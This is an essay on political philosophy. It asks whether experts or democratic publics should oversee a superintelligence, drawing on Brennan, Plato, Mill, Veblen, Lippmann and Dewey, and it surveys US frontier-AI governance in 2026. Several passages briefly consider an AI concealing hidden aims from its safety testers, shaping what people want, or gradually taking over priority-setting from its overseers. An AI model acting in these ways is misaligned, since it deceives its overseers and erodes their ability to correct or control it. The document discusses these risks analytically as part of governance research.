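# Epistocracy and democratic control in the oversight of superintelligence

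## What oversight of a superintelligence involves and who holds it now

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. None exists, so no one oversees one now. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that the leaders of major AI laboratories expect one within years. Researchers as a group were more cautious. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence, was 2047.

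If someone builds a superintelligence and keeps it under human direction, some group will have the authority to set its goals and limits, approve its major actions, or stop it. This group is the oversight body, and it could be a company's board, a government agency or a council of several states. Good engineering cannot settle who belongs on it. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal write that a "controllable" system presupposes someone who controls it. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that at least matches the median human at any cognitive task, but the point applies even more to a superintelligence.

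Those who want overseers to be chosen for their knowledge can draw on two traditions. Epistocracy is a system in which political power depends by law on knowledge or competence. Technocracy is government by people with technical expertise, usually a small group of specialists. The two overlap, but a country can have one without the other. A country that gave the vote only to the ten million citizens who passed an exam would be an epistocracy but hardly a technocracy. A president who happened to appoint only engineers would run a technocracy, even though no law tied power to competence.

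Democratic control means that the public, directly or through representatives, sets the overseers' mandate and can replace them. The overseers may still be experts, and citizens need not vote on each decision. But consultation alone is not democratic control. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, arguing that whoever accepts inputs already controls the agenda and chooses where inputs are welcome.

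Legitimacy here means that enforcing a decision is morally permissible. Authority, as philosophers use the term, is the power to create a moral duty to obey a decision because of who made it. Suppose an oversight body orders a laboratory to switch off its system, and the engineers on duty think the order is a mistake. The order is legitimate if the body may rightly send someone to cut the power. The body has authority if the engineers ought to comply because it gave the order, even though they disagree. Enforcement can be legitimate without authority, as when a passer-by rightly takes the car keys from a drunk driver but has no general claim to his obedience. Most of the philosophy behind these terms concerns voters and governments, so applying it to an oversight body is this report's inference unless a cited author does so.

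### Six decisions

An oversight body would have to choose the system's goals, decide how much risk is acceptable, judge whether the system is safe, approve particular actions, order a shutdown if needed, and choose its members' successors. No such body exists to observe, so this list and the estimates of how technical each decision is are inferences from what directing a superintelligence would require.

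Choosing a superintelligence's goals is almost entirely a choice between values. Someone must decide whether the system should spend its first year on curing disease, cheap energy or defences against pandemics, and who should benefit first. Knowing how neural networks learn does not help anyone rank these options. Technical knowledge helps in judging which goals the system can pursue and whether a goal as written will produce the intended behaviour. Lazar and Pascal would first ask whether to build AGI at all, and they want democratic publics to decide. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

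Deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment, even when the risk is expressed as a number. Suppose engineers estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that switching the system on kills everyone alive, about eight billion people, and that otherwise it saves ten million lives a year. The expected loss is eight million lives, so a body that counted only expected deaths would favor switching it on, since the expected lives saved would exceed that loss within the first year. Many people would still refuse, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing and because the eight billion people at risk were never asked. Estimating the probability takes expertise, but that expertise does not by itself give anyone special standing to decide whether to accept the risk.

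Judging whether the system is safe is the most technical of the six. The body would have to weigh test results, look for hidden aims and forecast behaviour in untested situations, all for a system whose reasoning it may be unable to follow. Even here, somebody has to set a standard of proof, which requires a value judgement about which mistake is worse. A body that demands overwhelming evidence will sometimes hold back a harmless system for years, while one that accepts "probably fine" will sometimes release a dangerous one.

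The mix of factual questions and value judgments varies from one action to another. If the system proposed to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, specialists could estimate the fall in temperature and the shift in rainfall, but their expertise could not settle whether it is acceptable for one region to lose its rains so that others escape heatwaves. Somebody must also decide which actions count as major, because a system working at machine speed might propose thousands a day, far more than any committee could read. The rule for deciding this could matter more than the committee's votes.

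A shutdown order involves a more even mix of technical questions and questions of value. Whether the system is malfunctioning and whether the off switch will work are technical questions, while how much loss to accept when hospitals or power grids depend on the system is a question of values. Rost sets two conditions for shutting down any AI with governing power: the authority to override it must rest with identifiable human institutions, and using that authority must not require abilities that the people who hold it lack. If only the system can work out what its shutdown would break, nobody meets the second condition, including a panel of experts.

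Choosing successors may be the most important item on the list. A small part of the task is technical, namely checking that candidates know enough. The rest is deciding whose judgement to trust, whom the members should answer to and how long they should serve. New members go on to take all the other decisions, so the outlook of whoever picks them affects goals, risk limits and shutdowns. Where existing members do the picking, they can choose people like themselves, which is one route to what the sociologist Robert Michels called the iron law of oligarchy, the tendency of organisations to come under the control of a few.

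On this account, only the safety judgement is mainly technical. This is a problem for the view that technical qualification should be the only requirement for membership, but it doesn't defeat that view, because facts and values are hard to separate in practice. A member who misunderstands what the system can do may choose a goal that sounds kind but has terrible results. An expert can also hide a value judgement in a test threshold that no lay member knows to question.

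### Why the stakes differ from ordinary regulation

When an aviation regulator makes a mistake, an aircraft may crash. Investigators find out why, the regulator changes the rule, and voters can punish the government that appointed the regulator's leaders. This works because society survives the mistake and can remove the people responsible. Some mistakes in overseeing a superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from them.

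The less obvious problem is removing whoever directs the system. A system might spot engineered viruses, block attacks on power grids and restrain other dangerous AI systems so well that people stop paying for the older, less effective defences. Ten years later, switching it off to install another would leave everyone exposed during the changeover, and the more dangers it holds back, the greater that exposure would be. Whoever directs it could then say, perhaps truthfully, that removing them is dangerous, and could hold power indefinitely without threatening anybody.

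The overseers of a superintelligence can be replaceable even if the system itself is hard to replace. Command of the American nuclear arsenal, for example, passes from one president to the next while the missiles stay in place. The worry that overseers would hold power permanently is justified only if they personally hold the means of control, choose their own successors, or can use the system's skill at persuasion and surveillance against people who want to remove them. The worry is also weaker if several comparable systems exist, since one could provide security while another changed hands. Much therefore depends on the handover rules that people write before the system becomes indispensable, because afterwards any reform would need the agreement of overseers who would lose by it.

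Rost considers a related case, in which the AI itself holds governing authority, and his point about delegation also applies here. Legislatures can delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor and assess what these bodies do and take the power back. With a far more capable agent, this relationship could be reversed, because the agent would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understands the agent. A human institution served by a superintelligence might have a similar advantage over the public, though this is an inference from Rost's argument and assumes the system really does serve that institution.

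The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that freedom means nobody has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with you at will. On that view, overseers who had good intentions and never misused the system would still dominate everyone else if nobody could check them.

The overseers might not keep their power either. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI governs better than people do, its users will first let it carry out tasks, then select them, and finally set a society's priorities. Rost similarly expects constant pressure to widen the mandate of an agent that outperforms every human institution. An oversight body could therefore become hard for the public to remove while gradually losing its own power to the AI.

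### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

The official American terms for AI are misleading. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term, for now, means exactly what the old one means in statute. The accord and the task force that bear the name deal with present-day AI.

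The leaders of a few companies make most of the decisions listed above for those systems: what to train a model to do, how much risk to run, when to release it and when to withdraw it. Lazar and Pascal complained that "a few people at very few companies" were making the choice to pursue AGI, and that a board of directors cannot adequately represent the societies it would change. American federal policy in 2026 has largely left this power with the companies. In June the president ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, before release. The scheme is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan,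 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

The president and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Each also promises that an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

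The signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met officials again on December 3 and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

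A company will hire its own auditor, who will report to a committee of the company's board. This gives outsiders some view of the safety judgement but no say over goals, acceptable risk or shutdown. The companies' promises may still gain some force. Arnold & Porter expect that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them.

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the tech industry. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. An epistocrat would probably object to the appointment, but a democrat has less reason to, since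 an elected president chose Clayton and the Senate had confirmed him as intelligence chief in July. The task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), though in Lazar and Pascal's terms such consultation is input and not control.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force reportedly coordinates and advises. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day clock that runs to mid-February 2027, and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk. One of its vice chairs will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders warned companies that they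 would not tolerate late notification, but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The charter does propose examining whether to make such notification a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which also quotes Representative Lori Trahan's objection that the effort lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

The government has little technical capacity of its own. Its testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics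 fear political interference with the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention.

State legislatures are a separate source of rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal in June to write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism". That would take an act of Congress, and the Congress elected in November may be more willing to legislate than the last. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Wiblin, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong legislation, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290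 in the House. By his count, the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats.

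## Brennan's argument for keeping power from the incompetent

Much of the recent debate about epistocracy centers on the work of the philosopher Jason Brennan. He starts from the premise that a vote gives the voter power over other people as well as over themselves. In a country with a million voters, each holds one millionth of the electorate's power, and in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) thinks everyone else may fairly ask why that voter should have even that much power over them. He argues that it is wrong to force people to live under the decisions of incompetent voters for the same reason that it is wrong to force someone to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon.

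### From bad juries to bad electorates

Brennan asks the reader to imagine three juries in criminal trials. The ignorant jury pays no attention to the evidence and convicts anyway. The irrational jury listens to some of it, then convicts because of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The morally unreasonable jury convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. In each case the jurors later admit how they decided, or other strong evidence reveals it. Brennan argues that these verdicts lack legitimacy, meaning the state may not enforce them, and authority, meaning the defendant has no duty to submit to them.

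He draws the competence principle from these cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the decision-makers were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if they made the decision in an incompetent and unreasonable way.

The principle therefore applies to single decisions as well as to the people who make them. Suppose a jury hears a hundred cases, decides ninety-nine of them carefully and convicts the last defendant on a whim. The fair hearings given to the other ninety-nine don't justify his conviction, because his own freedom is at stake.

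An incompetent decision that turns out right by luck still violates the principle. A physician who prescribes whatever drug the letters in a witch doctor's alphabet soup happen to spell wrongs the patient, even if the drug is the correct one, because ordinary care would have avoided the risk. By the same reasoning, a careful jury that convicts an innocent person has made a terrible mistake but has not violated the principle.

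Brennan never says exactly how much competence is enough, but his book *Against Democracy* (2016) gives some conditions, which Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024) collect in *Democracy and Knowledge*. Competent voters act on good, widely available information, avoid superstition and systematic error, weigh evidence in a moderately rational and unbiased way, and know their own limits. *Against Democracy* adds the examples of an impaired jury, which can't follow the evidence, and a corrupt jury, which takes bribes. It also softens the principle slightly, so that incompetent decisions are now only *presumed* unjust.

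The argument about juries extends fairly easily to officials. People cannot opt out of a government's decisions, just as a defendant cannot opt out of a verdict, and the results can be just as serious. A central bank with bad policies can help turn a recession into a depression. Most states already accept that officials should be competent, which is why judges need law degrees.

Brennan holds voters to the same test because they choose the people who hold office, though extending the principle to them is more controversial. He imagines electorates that match his juries, in which the majority picks a candidate at random, out of wishful thinking, or because the candidate is white. Everybody else, including children and resident foreigners, then has to live under a ruler the majority chose without adequate grounds. His historical example is the Germans who voted for the Nazis. He writes that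 they weren't responsible for everything that followed, but that any reasonably well-informed person could have foreseen much of it.

One objection is that an electorate might be competent even if most of its members are not, because the errors of ignorant voters could cancel out and leave the informed ones to decide. Brennan replies that most democratic theorists doubt this happens in real elections, and he doesn't pursue the objection. He adds that voters have little reason to study the issues because a single vote almost never changes a result. He therefore thinks the principle may require screening voters individually.

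Another doubt is whether elections are comparable to murder trials. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* tests this on the British general election of 2017. Researchers had linked cuts in health and social care spending to nearly 45,000 more deaths than expected in England between 2012 and 2014, and the two main parties disagreed about ending the cuts. If the estimate holds, the vote affected who lived and died, although the paper concedes that the example may exaggerate. It concludes that voters need more competence when the stakes are higher. If every party on the ballot is sound, a voter who knows little can't do much harm.

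### The anti-authority tenet

Defences of epistocracy usually argue that some citizens should have authority over the rest because they know more about politics. The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowledge does not confer authority. Brennan says his argument never needed it to. He relies instead on what he calls the "anti-authority tenet", which holds that when some citizens are morally unreasonable, ignorant or incompetent about politics, this justifies *not* giving them authority over others. In an essay republished as Erraticus' *Epistocracy*, he says that knowledgeable people don't deserve to rule, but that everyone else deserves not to live under incompetent decisions.

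Brennan's tenet rules out giving power to the incompetent, but it leaves open who should rule, and even whether anyone should. A driving test similarly keeps people who fail it off the road without entitling those who pass to drive the school bus.

In practice, though, excluding some people gives power to others. If an exam excludes 40 of a town's 100 voters, each remaining voter's share of power grows from a hundredth to a sixtieth, and together the 60 govern 40 neighbours who have no vote. Brennan could answer that the 60 already had power and that the exam only removed a danger. That answer is reasonable when few people fail. But if 97 fail, their unfitness doesn't explain why the other three should run the town, since the town could instead train more voters or leave more decisions to individuals. The smaller the remaining group, the more it needs a positive argument for its power, which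 the tenet doesn't provide.

### Is an exam the lesser injustice?

Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would be unjust too. Reasonable people disagree about where competence begins, so any pass mark would fail Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, under which political power must be justifiable to every qualified point of view. But he thinks an exam would be the lesser injustice. He argues that it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as a policy of enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. Since enforcing those verdicts is clearly worse than having a voting age, he concludes that universal suffrage must be worse than an exam.

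The comparison with the voting age is somewhat persuasive. A minimum age is a crude test of competence that excludes a well-informed seventeen-year-old and admits David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan. Most people tolerate this. An exam would also be imprecise, but adults who failed could study and try again. Brennan would even let it replace the voting age, so that a three-year-old prodigy who passed could vote. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, similarly argues that the easiest way to reconcile excluding children with how adults are treated is to hold both to one standard.

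But a voting age has two advantages over an exam. It excludes everyone in a country for the same number of years, so the burden evens out over a lifetime, whereas someone who kept failing the exam would be excluded for life. Also, nobody can manipulate how age is defined, but somebody has to write the exam, and Brennan concedes that interest groups would fight to control it.

Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, thinks that excluding competent teenagers is a serious injustice which Brennan dismisses too lightly. If he is right, showing that a voter exam is no worse than a voting age does little to defend the exam. Munn also points out that democracies already apply a competence standard to some adults. Australian law, for example, excludes people of unsound mind who cannot understand what enrolling and voting mean. Munn would keep that low standard and extend the vote to the young people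 who meet it.

The comparison with bad juries is weaker. Brennan's jurors confess to deciding badly, or strong evidence shows that they did. The evidence about elections, such as surveys of what voters know or studies finding that they punish incumbents for bad weather, is mostly about voters in general. This evidence may make it likely that voters decided a particular election badly, but it doesn't prove it as a confession would. It would be monstrous for a court to enforce a verdict it knew to be corrupt, but much easier to forgive if the court knew only that jurors on average do poorly on civics tests.

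The remedies also differ, because a court that throws out a verdict can order a new trial or release the defendant, but a country cannot go without a government while it looks for better voters. Universal suffrage therefore has to be compared with whatever would replace it. Munn argues that the replacement only moves the harm, because the excluded would lose control over their own life, liberty and property. This is a little overstated, since Brennan objects to careless decisions, not only to lost control, and the excluded might well live under more careful decisions. Munn argues more convincingly that a risk is not "undue" merely because it is above zero. Brennan sets no threshold, so it is hard to say when an electorate poses an undue risk.

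Even a strict exam would not satisfy the competence principle. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* imagines a country of 40 million eligible voters in which only one per cent pass. Those 400,000 people are all able to vote well, but nothing stops them from tossing a coin, reading tea leaves or selling their votes. Brennan can reply that careless voting would at least become rarer, but that is a prediction, and he admits that nobody knows how well voter exams would work. He suggests trying one in a single American state first, preferably a relatively uncorrupt one such as New Hampshire. His argument gives a reason to run that trial, but it doesn't establish that universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

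### Five forms of epistocracy

*Against Democracy* discusses five ways to tie power to knowledge. Under restricted suffrage, only citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge may vote or run for office. The test could be easy enough for the top 95 per cent of citizens to pass, as in a passage that Brennan (2016) quotes from the book. Under plural voting, everyone keeps one vote, and people who pass a test or meet some other standard get extra ones.

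The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed the enfranchisement lottery. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra, 2021) describes a random draw before each election that would exclude most citizens. Those left in the sample would have to learn about the candidates before they could vote. The draw keeps the voters representative, and the training makes them better informed. Brennan is sympathetic but doubts that a couple of days' training would be enough, since most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester.

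López-Guerra answers that voters need to know which policies are likely to work, not why. He calls the opposite view the "expertise fallacy". A parent can make a competent decision about a child's brain surgery after consulting several neurologists. Similarly, panels of specialists could score each candidate's proposals, and voters could learn the scores in minutes. If he is right, a person can be competent to decide a question without being an expert on it, which weakens the case for reserving an oversight body for engineers. But his example assumes that the parent can find honest neurologists who broadly agree.

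An epistocratic veto keeps universal suffrage and the elected legislature but lets a body with restricted membership block the legislature's laws, though not pass its own. In his National Interest essay *Against Democracy*, which shares its title with his book, Brennan imagines a board of economic advisers striking down protectionist laws, much as judges strike down unconstitutional ones.

The last form is government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, takes a quiz on politics and gives some demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if it had been well informed. Suppose a country is 60 per cent rural and 40 per cent urban, but three-quarters of its well-informed people live in cities. Among the well-informed, 70 per cent of rural voters and 30 per cent of urban voters support a new dam. If the vote were limited to well-informed people, the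 dam would get 40 per cent and lose. The simulation weights each group by its share of the whole population, so the dam gets 54 per cent and wins. The method is meant to answer the demographic objection, which is that people selected for knowledge may share hidden biases.

None of these is rule by a small group of specialists. Brennan explicitly distinguishes epistocracy from technocracy, by which he means experts managing citizens and attempting large-scale social engineering. He therefore uses the word to describe how a government rules and what it tries to do more than who holds power. He notes that many democrats favour technocracy and that an epistocrat can reject it. He thinks any reasonable epistocracy would keep the usual checks and balances and spread power among many people. He also suggests letting the public vote on what counts as political competence, because people can say what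 makes a good president even if they are bad at picking one.

Other writers use the word "epistocracy" more broadly than Brennan does. *Epistocracy and Public Interests* counts Plato's guardianship, which has no elections, as one form of it. A closed council of experts could therefore count as epistocratic, but not as the kind of epistocracy Brennan defends.

### Applying the principle to an oversight body

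Applying Brennan's argument to the overseers of a superintelligence is an inference, but it fits them better than it fits voters in two respects, since the stakes are higher and almost nobody would have consented to their power. If the overseeing body belonged to one country, people everywhere else would be like Brennan's resident foreigners, bound by a choice they had no part in.

The body's small size removes another difficulty. One member of a nine-person committee often casts the deciding vote, so he cannot say, as a voter in a large country can, that his ignorance changes nothing. The small size also weakens one of Brennan's reasons for screening, because it gives each member a strong incentive to study. But a member who studies hard may still fail to understand the test results, so some check on ability would remain reasonable.

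Brennan's three juries suggest that the principle would exclude from the body a member who approves a launch without opening the safety report, one who trusts the system because of a prophecy, and one who lets a region lose its rains because he despises the people who live there. A technical exam might catch the first two but not the third, who could be a brilliant engineer, so the principle requires more than technical qualification.

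The competence principle does not justify a small council. Suppose only one person in a thousand could pass the test. Out of eight billion people, eight million would still qualify, and the principle gives no basis for choosing nine of them to hold power and excluding the rest. There may be other grounds for keeping the council small, such as secrecy or speed in an emergency, but these need their own defence, since the other 7,999,991 people would also be competent.

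Two of the five forms could be adapted without creating such a council. A panel of engineers could veto running an unsafe system, while an elected body chose the system's goals. A veto can also do harm, though, because a panel that blocks a harmless system also blocks the cures it might have found. Alternatively, ordinary people chosen by lottery could hear from specialists and vote on how much risk to accept. Brennan's advice to start small is harder to follow with superintelligence, because a failed experiment in controlling one may be impossible to undo, whereas a state can repeal a bad voter exam. The best substitute might be to try these arrangements on today's weaker systems first.

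The principle also applies to the experts. Nine distinguished engineers might make forty careful decisions, then hear that a rival is about to launch and approve their own system without reading the final test results. By Brennan's reasoning, that approval is illegitimate despite the forty decisions before it, even if the system then works perfectly.

Someone has to be able to find out whether an oversight body has decided carelessly. Its members are poorly placed to do this because they would be judging their own conduct. The people who receive its orders can't each decide either. If technicians could ignore any shutdown command they considered careless, the body might be unable to stop the system when it mattered. Courts solve the same problem with juries by letting a judge outside the jury room overturn the verdict. An oversight body would need a similar reviewer, with access to its records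 and the power to suspend its decisions. The auditors under the White House accord are only partly independent, since companies hire them.

The reviewer often doesn't have to know more than the experts, or be reviewed in turn by someone still more expert, because the principle concerns how people decide. An intelligent outsider can find out whether the members read the results, took money from a laboratory or ignored a written warning. Only specialists can detect other failures, such as a statistical error that runs through every test, and for those the reviewer would need independent technical advice.

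The principle does not require the reviewer to be elected, so a court or a second panel of experts might serve. But if the overseers could appoint the reviewer, or decide what the reviewer saw, they would again be judging themselves.

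## The older case for government by experts

Brennan argues that incompetent people should not hold power, which leaves open who should. Older writers answered that some people have knowledge a government needs, and that this is a reason to give them power. *The Case for Epistocratic Republicanism* (Blunt 2020) names Plato and John Stuart Mill as the main forerunners of epistocracy. In the 1920s two Americans, the economist Thorstein Veblen and the journalist Walter Lippmann, made related arguments about industrial society. These four writers disagree about what the experts know and how much power that knowledge should give them.

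### Knowing the good and knowing the machinery

In Book VI of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a city to a ship. The captain, whom readers usually take to stand for the citizens, is tall and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, raid the stores and call whoever led the mutiny an able seaman. They call the true pilot, who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, a star-gazer. Socrates grants that the pilot is useless on such a ship, but he blames the crew for not using him. He argues that a pilot shouldn't have to beg sailors to let him steer, any more than a doctor should have to beg the sick to accept treatment.

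Critics often object that a navigator knows how to reach a port but has no special knowledge of which port the passengers should want. Plato's rulers, however, can choose the destination as well, because they must also know the good, without which Socrates thinks all other knowledge is worthless. But Socrates cannot say what the good is and offers only a comparison with the sun. He also expects very few people to qualify, since people who learn quickly are seldom steady enough to rule, and steady people tend to be poor students.

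Using the ship to defend a council of AI engineers means leaving out this half of the argument. The engineers are pilots at most, and by Plato's standard a technical exam would not qualify them to choose a superintelligence's goals. In *The Republic*, Socrates also warns that gifted people do the worst harm when they are badly educated, and that flatterers court a promising young man early to use the power he will have later. Rulers must therefore complete years of study and pass tests of character in hardship, danger and pleasure. In Book VI, citizens have no way to remove a ruler who passes these tests and then goes wrong. The political scientist Robert Dahl later raised this weakness as an objection to what he called guardianship.

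Veblen (1921) argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* that modern industry had become a single system of interlocking processes, each dependent on all the others. In his view, engineers kept the system running and were the only people competent to manage it. But they took orders from financiers who understood the technology less and less, and who held output below capacity to keep prices up. He called the engineers the "general staff" of industry and wanted them to be free to run it as they saw fit.

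This complaint applies fairly well to AI. Many of the researchers who understand a frontier model work for executives who decide when to release it and have commercial reasons to hurry. The match isn't perfect, because Veblen's financiers restricted production and some AI executives are researchers themselves. The larger difference is that Veblen took the purpose of industry as settled, while people choosing goals for a superintelligence would have to argue about its purpose. He thought industry should produce plenty of goods without waste and share them equitably. An engineer can measure waste but isn't trained to judge what share is equitable.

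Veblen also sketched the small executive council that would take over. It would consist of engineers responsible for resources, transport and distribution, with economists to advise them because few engineers knew any economics. He would bar everyone trained in business from positions of responsibility because he thought they could only think about production in terms of profit. The group that prepared the change would form by "self-selection" among people who already cared about efficiency and fair distribution.

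That is a worrying way to start a body with power over everyone, because its members would share an outlook from the first day and a rule like Veblen's would let them reject critics as unfit. The rule has some merit, since people with a financial stake in a launch probably should not judge whether it is safe. But training can narrow an engineer's view as well as a banker's. Veblen himself had doubts about what the engineers would do with industry once they controlled it, writing that "the best they can do may not be good enough." He also thought the change was remote, because American engineers were loyal to their employers and the public regarded them as cranks.

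### A larger say, or only better information

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that everyone with an interest in a decision should have a voice, but not an equal one. If two people who share a business disagree, he reasoned, it is worse for the person with better judgement to yield than for the other to do so. He therefore wanted educated people to have extra votes. Until there was a reliable system of examinations, occupation could serve as a rough test, so a foreman might get more votes than a labourer, and a member of a profession more than a foreman. He rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes, except as a temporary makeshift, and insisted that anyone, however poor, be able to earn them by passing a voluntary examination.

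Mill distinguished sharply between giving someone less influence and giving them none. He thought people could accept that others understood a shared problem better, but that anyone would rightly feel insulted at being counted as nobody. He therefore differs from anyone who would exclude the public from oversight altogether.

He also held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else. In a town with 100 graduates and 900 other voters, giving each graduate eight votes would stay within this limit, with 800 votes against 900, but giving each ten would let the graduates win every election alone. Mill thought people behaved best when they were "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason." Those who hold all the power, whether one person, a few or a majority, no longer have to persuade anyone and soon stop listening. Under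 the same limit, technical experts could hold at most four seats on a nine-member oversight body that decided by simple majority.

Mill also gave specialists a second, larger role. He thought a large assembly was fit to control the business of government but not to do it, just as a commander could not direct an army well while fighting in the ranks. He therefore proposed a commission, no larger than a cabinet, to draft all the country's laws. Parliament could pass a bill, reject it or send it back, but could not alter it. The commissioners would have to draft whatever both Houses asked for, or resign. They would serve five-year terms, and Parliament could have them removed earlier for misconduct or for refusing its instructions.

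An oversight body could work in a similar way. Specialists would write the safety standards and the shutdown plan, and an elected assembly would accept them, reject them or ask for something different. The specialists would have considerable influence, since an assembly given a thousand technical pages that it cannot amend will be tempted to approve them. Lazar and Pascal's warning about whoever controls the agenda applies here, although Mill's Parliament can order a bill that the commission would never have proposed. The procedure would also be too slow for an emergency. Mill thought urgent administrative work went better under one person than under a board, so a faithful adaptation might let a single official order the shutdown and let the assembly dismiss that official.

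Lippmann doubted that the public could follow events closely enough to control them. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of *Public Opinion* (Lippmann, 1922), describes an island where English, French and German residents lived together in 1914, with no telegraph cable and a mail steamer only every sixty days. In mid-September they learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann thought citizens of large countries were in much the same position, because they act on pictures of a world they cannot see, assembled from scraps of news. He did not think better schools or newspapers would be enough to correct this.

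Lippmann's remedy in *Public Opinion* was to attach bureaus of experts to government departments. The experts would collect and organise the facts, and officials would go on making the decisions. He wanted the experts to have tenure for life and to be dismissed only after a trial by their professional colleagues. So he defended a body that elected politicians could not dismiss, but he gave it no power to command anybody. Under his proposal, a permanent laboratory could test a superintelligence and publish its findings, but it could not decide whether to switch the system on.

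In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) expected even less of the public than he had before. He argued that nobody could be competent in everything, and that experts were as much outsiders as anyone else on subjects beyond their own field. He thought the public should leave the details alone and intervene in a crisis by supporting or opposing the people in charge. It could judge them by outward signs, such as whether they accepted open inquiry. That test is useful for AI because a voter who cannot understand a safety evaluation can still notice that a laboratory has refused to let anyone else run one.

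The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he replied that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who lose touch with ordinary people lose the information they need and become a class with interests of their own. Engineers who predict that spraying particles into the atmosphere will cut a region's rainfall by a tenth may not know which villages would fail, but farmers there could tell them.

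Dewey's reply works best for harms that people feel while there is still time to act. The first serious error in a superintelligence's safety test might leave nobody able to complain, and people might not feel any harm from a system that gradually shaped what they wanted. His argument therefore gives those affected a strong claim to help choose the system's goals and judge its major actions, but a much weaker claim to assess whether it is hiding something.

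### Expert power over one kind of problem

Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* is a modern proposal that aims to keep the advantages of expert rule while confining it to particular subjects. It defends rule by "specialised institutions" in fields such as public health, climate and disaster relief. Such an institution must meet three conditions. First, it must have the best available knowledge of a subject that isn't mainly political, and outsiders must be unable to work out that knowledge for themselves. Second, it must have the standing to be believed on that subject. Third, it must be able to issue orders that the state will enforce.

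Limiting experts' authority to particular subjects avoids one problem with Plato's scheme, which is that people disagree about who knows what is good for a country. Jeffrey thinks people broadly accept the standards by which doctors and climate scientists recognise one another's expertise. She also thinks speed matters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics blamed slow emergency declarations and the inexperience of the director of FEMA, the American disaster agency. She imagines merging the agency with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would automatically trigger its emergency powers. An oversight body could adopt a similar trigger, so that a failed safety test would cut the system's power without a vote, though somebody would still have to decide in advance what counted as failing.

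According to Jeffrey, the institution's right to rule must come from its expertise and hold even without elected officials' approval. If its power comes from those officials, the arrangement is democratic. Her main existing example, the World Trade Organization's ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products, is not very convincing. The organization can settle such disputes because governments gave it that power by treaty. The case also depended largely on European moral concern for seals, which has little to do with technical knowledge.

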